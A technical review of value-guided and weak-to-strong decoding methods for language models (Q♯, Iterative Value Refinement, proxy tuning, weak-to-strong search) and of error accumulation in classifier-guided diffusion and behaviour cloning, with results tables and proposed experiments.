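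In Viano and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, the interactive value-based method did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and a value-based method trained on recordings. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's, which is similar to a small scorer guiding a large model. But their learner learns from the expert's actions without rewards, whereas a scorer is trained directly on rewards, so the proof that recordings are insufficient does not directly apply to scorers.

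### A target that moves

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Iterative Value Refinement, which also retrains the scorer on steered text but labels it differently. In the first round, the base model writes four answers to each prompt, and every prefix gets the final reward of its answer as a label. In the second round, the steered model writes the answers from beginning to end, so the scorer learns how well the steered model, rather than the base model, will finish a prefix.

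Suppose the base model completes a half-finished solution correctly 20 per cent of the time, and the steered model 60 per cent. The average label for that prefix is 0.2 in the first round and 0.6 in the second. Each improvement in the scorer changes the steered model, which changes the correct labels again.

Liu and colleagues want the labels to change, because they define the ideal rating as the expected reward when the best possible steered model finishes the text. Their labels also reflect what will happen in use. If the scorer tends to mislead the model after a certain kind of opening, the steered completions will fail and the opening will get a lower rating. Q♯'s labels would not reflect this, because the base model finishes the training texts without steering.

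The disadvantage is that the ratings no longer steer generation toward the target distribution. Base completions alone are enough to calculate the exact scorer. Zhou and colleagues show that this scorer also equals the best steered model's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Iterative Value Refinement includes the reward but not the penalty, so even with perfect training it would sample from a different distribution.

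Liu and colleagues compared successive rounds of scorer training, using beam search over short blocks of text. On dialogue, with Llama 3 8B as the base model, the second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the first round raised the average reward from the unsteered model's 3.2 to 4.25, and the second raised it only to 4.3.

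Both tasks had at most 32 steered steps, because the researchers used blocks of four tokens for dialogue replies of up to 128 tokens and blocks of two for summaries of up to 64. The higher token limit for dialogue therefore doesn't show that compounding errors explain its larger gain. The figures of 0.3 and 0.05 are also hard to compare because they come from different reward models.

The same reward model labelled the training data and graded the results, so a higher reward could partly come from exploiting the model's flaws more effectively. As a check, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare steered dialogue with the base model's. It preferred the full method's answers 77.5 per cent of the time, against 68.5 and 64.9 per cent for two methods that trained only on base text. The higher reward is therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting flaws, but the full method differed from those two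 in more than its second round, so the comparison doesn't isolate that round's effect.

### Comparisons with Controlled Decoding

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with Controlled Decoding, whose scorer trains only on the base model's own text. Both steered 2024 models with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH:

| Base model and test | Unsteered accuracy (per cent) | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
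|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate in every row and stayed much closer to the base model. Training on steered text may explain these gains, but the methods also differ in their steering formula and training loss. Controlled Decoding steers with the exponential of the average reward and trains its scorer to minimize squared error. Q♯ steers with the average of the exponentiated rewards, and its scorer learns the whole distribution of rewards. When answers are either right or wrong, that distribution reduces to a single probability of success, which the scorer learns with the usual loss for yes-or-no questions.

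The formula alone can explain much of the difference in KL divergence. Suppose one continuation leads to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues normally used an exponent of ten times the reward. At that strength, Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds of the better continuation over the other by 2.7, while exact steering multiplies them by only 1.2. Controlled Decoding would therefore move further from the base model in this example even if its scorer rated steered text perfectly.

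One of their experiments trained both methods on the same data, which included no steered text. A language model had to find the path between two points in a star-shaped graph, and its original training had taught it to pick the first step at random. Steering with either method corrected this and brought accuracy close to 100 per cent. The paths were only five or eight points long, and success depended almost entirely on the first step, so errors had little chance to compound. But the experiment does show that a scorer can correct a serious fault in the base model without on-policy data.

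A better guide to the value of steered text is the set of ablations, in which Zhou and colleagues changed one part of Q♯ at a time and measured accuracy on validation problems:

| Version of Q♯ | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3.1, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled prefix per completion, one round | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| All later prefixes, squared error, one round | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| All later prefixes, Q♯'s own loss, one round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
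| All later prefixes, Q♯'s own loss, two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

The second round added 1.2 and 1.1 percentage points, and further rounds brought no major improvement. Changing the loss added 0.9 and 2.0 points, about as much as Q♯'s advantage over Controlled Decoding on the test problems. All of these differences are uncertain because each validation set has about 750 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy was also more than 20 points higher on the MATH validation set than on the test set, so the second round may have a different effect on harder or less familiar problems.

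### Better coverage or more data?

The gain from the second round, if it is real, could come from the steered prefixes in the new data or from the larger training set. In the first round, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question from the base model alone. In the second, they collected another set with steering, added it to the first and trained a new scorer from scratch. They dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, so steering could also have added hard questions that the base model had never solved.

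Some evidence suggests that the scorer simply needed more data. In the first round, before the data contained any steered text, using every later prefix of each completion instead of one raised accuracy by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, a larger improvement than the second round's. Liu and colleagues also improved their first-round results by using more base answers per prompt, up to about four.

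The KL divergence of 2.65 on GSM8K means that a typical steered answer is about 14 times as likely with steering as without it. On MATH, the divergence is 8.69, which corresponds to a factor of about 5,900. Sixteen base answers per question may therefore include something like the steered text on GSM8K, but are much less likely to on MATH. If better coverage were the main benefit of the second round, MATH should have gained more, but the two gains were almost equal. Given the sampling error, this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

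To separate the explanations, researchers would need to run several second rounds that differ only in who writes the new text:

| Who writes the opening | Who writes the ending | What an advantage over the previous row would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | (compared with no second round) the benefit of more data |
| Steered model | Base model | the benefit of covering steered prefixes |
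| Steered model | Steered model | the effect of moving labels |

Each version should use the same questions, number of labelled prefixes, loss and amount of training. Equal training is especially important for Iterative Value Refinement, because its second round appears to continue training the first round's scorer. The comparison would be more informative if repeated at several guidance strengths, because better coverage should help most when steering is strong and the text is long, while the benefit of more data should not depend much on either. On GSM8K, generating 16 answers to each training question would produce about 108,000 answers per version, which is practical with a small base model.

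Researchers have already made comparisons of this kind for models that imitate actions, and in 2026 some returned to DAgger to train language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software. A 30-billion-parameter teacher labelled every turn and took over some turns, fewer as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the smaller agent solved 27.3 per cent of tasks, against 22.9 per cent for one trained only on the teacher's successful runs. They also measured how far each agent diverged from the teacher on text the agent had produced. For the agent that only copied the teacher's runs, the KL divergence per token fell to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 for the same number of training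 samples.

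## Does a small model's guidance drift when it steers a larger model?

Q♯ and Iterative Value Refinement both train a scorer on text from the model it will steer. Repeating this for every large model is expensive, and many developers would rather reuse small models they already have. Guiding a large model with smaller, weaker ones is called weak-to-strong steering, and it adds two possible sources of error. The small models have to rate text that a more capable model wrote, and their ratings reflect how a small model would finish that text.

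### The ratio as a scorer

Proxy tuning, the method of *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, steers a large model with the ratio between a fine-tuned small model's probabilities and those of its untuned version:

steered(next | prefix) ∝ large(next | prefix) × tuned(next | prefix) / untuned(next | prefix)

Suppose only two words can follow "The film was". The untuned small model gives "good" and "dull" a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the ratios of tuned to untuned are 1.6 and 0.4. If the large model gives the words 0.7 and 0.3, multiplying by these ratios gives 1.12 and 0.12. The program divides both by their sum, 1.24, and "good" gets a probability of 0.90.

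This works only if all three models divide text into the same tokens. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction by ranking pieces of text instead of reweighting tokens. At each step, the large model writes several continuations, for example 30 tokens long, of each of a few partial answers. The program then keeps the extended answers with the highest ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's. Because the large model only has to supply samples, the method also works on models available only through a paid interface.

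The ratio can rate unfinished text because of how tuning works. If tuning maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the untuned model, and does so perfectly, then each token satisfies:

β × log(tuned(next | prefix) / untuned(next | prefix)) = V(prefix + next) − V(prefix)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and V is the highest expected reward, minus the penalty, that a tuned small model can reach from that prefix. Summing over the tokens of a partial answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value of the partial answer minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the steered large model may not achieve V, and they treat V as an approximation.

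### Why the rescaling constants stop cancelling

A ratio scorer is consistent for the untuned small model. Multiplying that model's probabilities by the ratios gives the tuned model's probabilities, which already sum to 1, so no rescaling is necessary. For a large model, the sum is:

c(prefix) = sum over next tokens of large(next | prefix) × tuned(next | prefix) / untuned(next | prefix)

In the film example, c is 1.24. If the large model had preferred "dull" by 0.7 to 0.3, c would have been 0.76. It equals 1 at every prefix if the large model agrees with the untuned one or if tuning changed nothing, but in general it varies. The probability of a whole output under proxy tuning is therefore:

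steered(output) = large(output) × tuned(output) / untuned(output) ÷ (product of c over all steps)

The target distribution has the same first three terms, but divides them by the same constant for every output. Proxy tuning divides them by a product that can differ from one output to another, which distorts the outputs' relative probabilities unless all the products are equal.

Small differences in c can compound into a large error. Suppose a text can begin in two ways, and c is 1.02 at each of the next 100 steps after one opening and 0.98 after the other. The products of c differ by a factor of about 55, so proxy tuning underweights the first opening by that factor relative to the second. If the steered model chooses the two openings equally often, its KL divergence from the target is about 0.02 after 10 steps and 1.3 after 100.

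This is bias accumulation, and better tuning of the small models would not remove it, because their ratio averages the final ratio over the small model's completions, while the exact scorer for the large model averages it over the large model's completions. A guidance strength other than 1 causes the same problem even when the models are the same size. At strength 2, the film ratios become 2.56 and 0.16, and their average under the untuned small model is 1.36 instead of 1.

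Weak-to-strong search has no rescaling constants, because it never changes the large model's probabilities. But it can still discard a good partial answer if the small models' ratio is a poor guide to how the large model would finish it.

Covariate shift is possible with either method. In one experiment, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews wrote the pairs of texts used to tune the small model, which then rated text by Llama 3 8B. Errors in what the small model learned from tuning do not cancel, but some of the other resulting error should, because the tuned model started as a copy of the untuned one and both may misjudge an unfamiliar prefix in the same way.

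### What happened in weak-to-strong search

Zhou and colleagues tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively and to summarize Reddit posts. They then used it to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters, about 65 times its size, and scored the results with the reward model that had labelled the training data. Among the steering methods they compared, search gave the best summaries and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. On film reviews, proxy tuning did better than search when its strength was set to the best value, 4. They suggest that changing single words is enough to make a review positive, while a good summary requires changes to longer passages.

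They also varied the chunk length, which sets how often the program selects among candidates. Short chunks worked best for reviews, but intermediate ones worked best for summaries. Short chunks may have done worse on summaries because more frequent selection gives errors more chances to compound, but it could also be because a few tokens give the small models little evidence to rank by.

A harder test used 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins after a correction for length. Two ready-made pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, did the steering. The tuned models scored only 13.2 and 9.5 by themselves. In this table, the first figure is for steering with Zephyr and the second for Tulu:

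| Large model | No steering | Proxy tuning | Best of N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 9.1 / 10.1 | 13.1 / 11.6 | 13.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 / 16.6 | 17.6 / 16.7 | 19.1 / 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | not possible | 25.4 / 22.4 | 27.2 / 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | not possible | 36.6 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | not possible | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.1 / 19.8 |

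The comparison with "best of N" is the most informative about compounding. In that method, the large model writes as many complete answers as search has candidates at one time, and the program applies the same ratio once, at the end. Search with chunks of 30 tokens applies it about ten times in a 300-token answer. Search scored higher in all ten comparisons, which suggests that repeated selection did more good than harm. Some of the leads are smaller than the standard error of a score, which is up to about 1.7 points.

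The results show no clear effect of the size gap either. Search improved the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by 3.0 to 4.3 points and the 70-billion-parameter models by 2.9 to 4.7, although the larger models had only 4 candidates at a time instead of 16. Proxy tuning hardly changed the score of either Llama 2 model. The small pairs were not earlier versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, so, as with the 70B model, the rescaling constants were not guaranteed to cancel.

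Proxy tuning scored poorly on some measures, but others from the same experiment placed it above search, which does not fit the explanation that reweighting every token causes drift. With Tulu steering Llama 2 70B, two separate reward models gave proxy tuning higher average scores than search (2.37 against 2.30, and −5.38 against −5.44), although the paper describes search as better on every measure. None of the measures tracked whether quality fell as an answer went on.

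### Trained scorers on larger models

The Q♯ experiments of Zhou and colleagues test a size gap in a different way. They trained scorers with 1 and 3 billion parameters to steer models with 70 billion, using text from those same large models. This removes the problem of transfer and leaves the question of whether a small network can judge a large one's partial solutions. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, first without steering and then with it:

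| Base model | Scorer | One answer (per cent) | Most common of eight answers (per cent) | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1B | 25.4 → 27.1 | 34.3 → 37.9 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1B | 45.6 → 46.4 | 55.6 → 55.5 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3B | 45.6 → 46.7 | 55.6 → 55.3 | 5.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1B | 43.9 → 46.7 | 57.0 → 60.1 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1B | 60.6 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 72.5 | 4.98 |
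| Llama 3.1 70B | 3B | 60.6 → 64.1 | 69.0 → 72.7 | 4.99 |

The 1B scorer improved single answers slightly less on the 70B models than on the 8B ones. A better model makes fewer mistakes to correct, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the ratings were worse. With 500 problems, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than the differences between the gains.

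The majority vote on Llama 3 70B got slightly worse with steering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that steering made answers more varied, which helped on hard problems but made correct answers less consistent on easy ones. The decline was one or two problems out of 500, though, so it may be due to chance.

Steering changed the 70B models' output distributions less than it changed the 8B models', which reduces the opportunity for covariate shift.

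Liu and colleagues tested whether a scorer trained on one model's answers could steer other models. They used Iterative Value Refinement to train a 1-billion-parameter scorer on answers from a 3B Llama model, then used it in beam search to steer that model and two others, a 1B and an 8B, that had supplied no training text. The average reward rose by 11.5 on the 1B model, 11.8 on the 3B model and 12.8 on the 8B model, so the scorer was at least as useful on the larger, unfamiliar model as on the 3B model.

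This is good evidence that a scorer's ratings can remain useful when the base model changes, but the change may still have reduced performance. A scorer trained on the 8B model's own answers might have done better, and the experiment did not include one. As in the dialogue test, some of the gain may come from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The test also did not vary the length of the answers, and its size gap of less than threefold is small compared with the gap between a 1B scorer and a 70B model.

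Another of their experiments did compare a model's own scorer with a borrowed one, using two versions of Llama 3 8B that differed in how reliably they resisted harmful requests. The safer version gave safe responses to 92.9 per cent of test prompts without steering, 96.1 per cent with a scorer trained on its own text and 97.5 per cent with one trained on the other version's text. The less safe version gave safe responses to 86.2 per cent with its own scorer and 81.0 per cent with the borrowed one. The scorer trained on the less safe version's text was therefore better for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that this version's answers were more varied and so made better training data. In this case, the content of the training text seems to have mattered more than which model wrote it. However, there were only 200 test prompts, and the difference between the two scorers on the safer model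 is small enough to be chance.

### Letting the small model write only the opening

Another way to limit accumulated error is to steer fewer steps. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small tuned model writes the opening of an answer and the large model finishes it without guidance.

The method is based on an experiment with more than 700 prompts. For each prompt, the experiment compared the first 100 tokens of a good answer with nine other openings written by a large model. The large model did not consistently assign the good opening a higher probability than its own, even though good openings were valuable for reaching a highly rated answer. When given more of a good answer, the model predicted the next tokens better, with most of the improvement near the beginning.

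The large model takes over when the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the last six drafted tokens first reaches 0.8. By default, the draft can't exceed 512 tokens.

A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the openings for three large models without instruction training. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected score rose from 2.5 to 20.1 for Llama 3 70B, from 2.5 to 23.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 3.3 to 23.3 for Gemma 2 27B. The large models' accuracy on school arithmetic and programming stayed the same or improved slightly, although tuning had made the small model worse at both.

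These results show that a large model can continue well from a good opening without further guidance. They are weaker evidence about drift, because the small model writes its own text and never rates the large model's. The program therefore avoids the unfamiliar prefixes and changing constants of proxy tuning. Song and colleagues also found that AlpacaEval scores rose when they made the switching rule stricter, so that the small model wrote more of the answer. The gain may therefore come partly from the small model's better training in following instructions, rather than from the large model's ability to build on a short opening.

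The Weak-to-Strong Decoding paper compares its method with ARGS, which uses a reward model to steer every token, but not with proxy tuning. ARGS lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.3 to 2.2 out of 10, while Weak-to-Strong Decoding raised it to 7.1. Compounding error could have caused ARGS to fail, but so could the unreliability of reward models on unfinished text.

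Steering only the opening can also make the output worse, depending on the task. The rest of an answer may need no guidance if an early choice settles its tone, but when any token can break a rule, as in strings that must not contain the letter c, the errors return as soon as steering stops.

### Ratio scorers against explicit scorers

A developer who wants to steer every token can use a ratio of two language models or train an explicit scorer to predict the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a 2024 observation that ratio scorers seem more effective for this purpose. They suggest the reason is that ratio scorers are consistent, which regression does not guarantee for explicit scorers. They add that ratio scorers may be harder to learn.

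Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, found a less clear pattern. They steered models towards two goals at once, such as being helpful and being funny, with different weights on each goal. Their main measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of reward combinations that a method's results match or exceed, so higher is better. In one version, each goal had its own scorer, and in another they averaged the scorers' parameters to make a single merged scorer:

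| Goals | No scorer | Ratio, separate | Explicit, separate | Ratio, merged | Explicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and funny | 9.46 | 9.65 | 10.95 | 9.65 | 10.09 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.87 | 7.12 | 7.18 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.50 |

Each kind of scorer did better in three of the six comparisons. The explicit scorer's largest advantage was on helpful and funny answers, and Xie and colleagues attribute this advantage to poor tuning of the model that the ratio scorer relies on. Tuning that model for humour was unstable, and they often had to stop early because it had moved too far from its starting point. A ratio scorer inherits such faults, whereas their explicit scorer for humour trained quickly and reliably.

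This does not contradict the theorem on consistent scorers, because a badly tuned pair can be consistent and still guide a model towards wrong answers.

The experiment also does not meet the theorem's conditions. The ratios compared tuned models with an ordinary fine-tuned model, but the program used them to steer an average of several tuned models. The ratio scorer was therefore not consistent for the model it steered, even though the models were the same size. The program also always took the highest-rated token, while the theorem concerns sampling. Similar problems would limit how much weak-to-strong steering gains from consistency, since the large model is never identical to the small untuned one and developers often choose a guidance strength other than 1.

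### An experiment on length and size

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to vary text length and the size of the steered model separately. The task should not get harder as the text gets longer. It could be to write a list of unrelated one-line film reviews, scored by multiplying a fixed classifier's ratings of the lines. Researchers could compare a ratio scorer with explicit scorers of the same size, at 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens, when steering the untuned small model itself and models about 8 and 70 times larger. All the models would need the same vocabulary, and the guidance strength should stay at 1.

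The distance from the target can be computed from numbers that the program already uses. For each steered text, let:

w = final score × product over all steps of (rescaling constant / rating of the chosen prefix)

Up to a constant, w is the target's probability of the text divided by the steered model's. It follows that:

KL(steered, target) = log(average of w) − average of log w

with both averages over steered texts. The calculation needs a rating for every possible next token, which a ratio scorer supplies automatically. The explicit scorers of Xie and colleagues also rate the whole vocabulary at once, so the cost would be manageable. When w varies enormously, a few texts dominate the first average and the estimate becomes unreliable, so the longest texts would need the most samples.

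For the ratio scorer, researchers should calculate the divergence twice. Using the pair's own final ratio as the score reduces w to the product of the constants c, which isolates the error from rescaling. Using the classifier's score adds the errors from tuning. Three comparisons would then separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | What a gap that widens with length would indicate |
|---|---|
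| Ratio scorer on a large model and on the untuned small model, using its own ratio as the score | Rescaling constants that no longer cancel |
| Explicit and ratio scorers on the untuned small model, using the classifier's score | An advantage from consistency that outweighs errors in tuning |
| Explicit scorers trained on the small and on the large model's text, both steering the large model | A loss from transferring ratings between models |

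If the ratio scorer is worse even at 100 tokens on the untuned small model, and the gap does not widen, the poor tuning that Xie and colleagues describe would be the more likely cause. If it is better there but loses its advantage as the steered model gets larger, consistency helps in principle, but the benefit disappears when the small model steers a larger one.

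## Does error also grow in classifier-guided diffusion?

A language model adds one token at a time and never changes earlier ones, whereas a diffusion model refines its whole output over many steps, often hundreds. In training, the diffusion model learns to predict the noise after varying amounts are added to real images. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a clean image remains. Learned scorers can steer this process too, so diffusion helps show whether compounding comes from steering in general or from writing text token by token.

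### From ratings to gradients

The rule that FUDGE applies to tokens also works for a denoising step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, started from it to derive classifier guidance:

P(next image | current image, label) ∝ P(next image | current image) × P(label | next image)

A program can rate 200 candidate tokens, but it can't rate every possible next image. Fortunately, the diffusion model's next-step distribution is a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance Σ. Over a small step, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line, whose slope g is the classifier's gradient. It gives the change to the pixels that raises the log-probability fastest. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line moves its mean and leaves its variance alone, so the program only has to shift the mean:

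guided mean = μ + s × Σ × g

Here s is the guidance strength. For a pixel with a mean of 0.30, a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 4, s = 1 moves the mean to 0.34 and s = 10 moves it to 0.70. The larger shift is four standard deviations, and the straight-line approximation may be inaccurate that far from the starting point, a source of error that token steering doesn't have.

The exact rating of a noisy image is again the value function, which here is the probability that the finished image will have the label. With exact gradients, a guidance strength of 1 and small enough steps, the sampler draws from the target distribution.

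To estimate this value, the classifier has to learn from noisy images. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, tested a classifier trained to recognize women in clean photographs of faces. As they added noise, its accuracy fell to chance before level 100 of 400. Such a classifier would perform no better than chance for more than three-quarters of the denoising steps, including all the early ones. Reward models trained only on complete answers have a similar problem with partial answers.

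One remedy is to give the classifier the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image. This restored most of the accuracy, but the gradients still changed more between neighbouring noise levels than those of a classifier trained on noise. Averaging the gradients over many steps made them about as stable. But an averaged gradient changes slowly even if it points the wrong way, so stability doesn't show that the guidance is right. Vaeth and colleagues took these measurements on real images with added noise, so the results show the effect of unfamiliar noise, but not whether guided images are harder to classify than unguided ones at the same noise level.

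### Stronger guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifiers on noisy images and tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in labelled classes. One diffusion model had learned without the labels and another with them. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. FID measures the distance between the two sets of images, so lower is better:

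| Diffusion model | Guidance strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

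At a guidance strength of 10, both models produced more realistic images with less variety, as measured by recall. A perfect classifier would also reduce variety, because raising its probabilities to the tenth power favours the most typical members of a class, so the fall in recall is not evidence of compounding error. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found a related effect in one-dimensional tests, where greater strength pushed samples further from the boundary between classes.

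At guidance strength 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50 per cent probability of belonging to the intended class, but on inspection they did not look like that class. Its scores were too high for images it had helped to produce. Raising the strength brought the scores close to 100 per cent and made the images look like the intended class, so stronger guidance from an imperfect scorer improved the output in this case.

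Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples, which are images that exploit a classifier's flaws. These are worth checking for because, as *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out, following a classifier's gradient is also how an attacker would try to fool it. FID might not reveal them, because it uses the internal features of another image classifier, which could have some of the same flaws.

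### An accurate classifier with the wrong slope

Training makes a classifier's probabilities accurate, but guidance uses their slope. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) proved that the probabilities can become almost perfect while the slope stays wrong. In their example, the true probability of a label depends smoothly on one coordinate, x, and the classifier multiplies it by 1 + sin(nx)/n, which adds ripples. As n grows, the ripples get lower but also closer together, so they stay just as steep.

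At n = 1,000, the classifier's probability for the label is never off by more than 0.1 per cent. Yet the ripples add as much as 1 to the slope of its logarithm, and the true slope never exceeds 0.67. Near x = 0, guidance would push the wrong way at about 30 per cent of points. Sahu and colleagues found that as n rose from 10 to 1,000, the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. With ripples of height 1/√n, the classifier still became more accurate, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

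These ripples would hardly matter in token steering, where the program compares ratings directly. If each rating is within 0.1 per cent of the truth, the error changes each token's probability by at most about 0.2 per cent. Developers can therefore ignore this failure when they steer text with ratings, but not when they use a reward model's gradient.

Adding noise smooths the true label probabilities. Sahu and colleagues also proved that if the classifier is equally smooth, a low KL divergence does guarantee an accurate gradient. Cutting the divergence by a factor of 100 cuts the bound on the squared gradient error by a factor of only about 10, and they proved that this rate is the best possible. They note that typical deep networks may not meet all of their conditions.

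### Adding up error over the denoising steps

More denoising steps do not necessarily mean more accumulated error. Theorists measure progress from noise to image in diffusion time, which a program can divide into any number of steps. Sahu and colleagues derive a bound for the finished images that weights each step's gradient error by the step's length. Doubling the number of steps halves the length of each, so the total hardly changes. The bound therefore depends on the average error over the process. Doubling the length of a text, by contrast, doubles the number of choices without reducing how much each one counts.

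The bound depends on gradient error on noisy images from the target class, so it does not require the classifier to be accurate on images that faulty guidance has produced. This resembles the whole-run guarantee for behaviour cloning. But training controls the classifier's average error over all classes, and a rare class may account for much of that error. The guarantee is also far weaker under strong guidance because it includes the factor s²/pˢ, where s is the guidance strength and p is the share of images in the target class. For one class in a thousand, this factor is 1,000 at strength 1 and 10³² at strength 10. The bound is a worst case, and at strength 10 it is too loose to be useful for images like those of Dhariwal and Nichol.

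Later denoising steps can also undo part of an error. Suppose the finished values follow a standard normal distribution. Denoising then pulls each value towards zero, shrinking any displacement by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of diffusion time. If the classifier's gradient is always too large by b, guidance at strength 1 adds 2b per unit of time, and the displacement settles at 2b, whereas the surplus of a's in the letter example keeps growing.

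However, denoising does not correct every error. If the finished images form two separate clusters, a small displacement near the midpoint between them can determine which cluster an image joins, and later steps then increase the displacement. Ordinary denoising can't return to an earlier noise level, but *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) makes this possible by adding noise back.

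Errors that increase with the displacement are more dangerous than constant ones. In the normal example, suppose the error in the gradient points outwards and equals 0.75 times the displacement. Guidance then pushes outwards faster than denoising pulls inwards, and the displacement grows 12-fold over five units of diffusion time. At a guidance strength of 2, it would grow about 22,000-fold. This growth can't continue indefinitely with a classifier, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero and its slope must eventually flatten, but that constraint doesn't apply to a reward model whose output has no upper limit.

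### Exponential growth in continuous control

Robot control provides clearer examples of exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that imitate an expert by choosing continuous quantities, such as the position of a robot's hand. Such a learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so counting the runs without a disagreement doesn't help. The size of each deviation matters, and so does whether the system makes it larger or smaller.

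Suppose a machine halves any displacement from its resting point at each step, and the expert leaves it alone. Every recording shows zero displacement and zero action. A learner that pushes outwards by 0.6 times the displacement matches all of these recordings. But when it controls the machine, the displacement becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times as large at each step, so a displacement of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues build on a proof that, for some tasks, the learner's error must grow exponentially with the number of steps even though the expert recovers from disturbances. If the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid this growth.

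Action chunking can prevent the growth when the system is stable on its own. The learner plans several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the result. Suppose the learner in the example wrongly predicts that its rule will shrink each displacement by 20 per cent per step. From a displacement of 1, it plans pushes of 0.60, 0.48, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.25. The machine still halves its current displacement at each step, so 0.62 remains after five steps, whereas reacting at every step would give 1.61. Twenty such chunks reduce the original 0.001 to less than a ten-millionth.

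Zhang and colleagues proved that carrying out actions in long enough chunks keeps the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's recordings, whatever the number of steps. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that the learner's plan is stable in its own model of the system. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting several actions but carrying out only one at a time did not give the same benefit. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that needs constant feedback.

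Unstable systems need recordings that show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. Noise injection produces these recordings. The expert chooses an action, the program adds random noise before carrying it out, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended. For smooth systems that the expert can stabilize, training on an equal mixture of noisy and ordinary runs gives an error bound that grows linearly with the number of steps. On HalfCheetah, enough noise did about as well as DAgger, without running the learner to collect data. The learner failed badly when the recordings kept the noisy actions instead of the intended ones.

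The exponential result does not carry over to text. Tokens are discrete, so a language model can reproduce an expert's choices exactly, with no small error in each one. Zhang and colleagues contrast continuous control with discrete settings such as language modelling, where error grows polynomially or not at all. Choosing text in blocks also differs from action chunking, because the base model still conditions on each token before generating the next.

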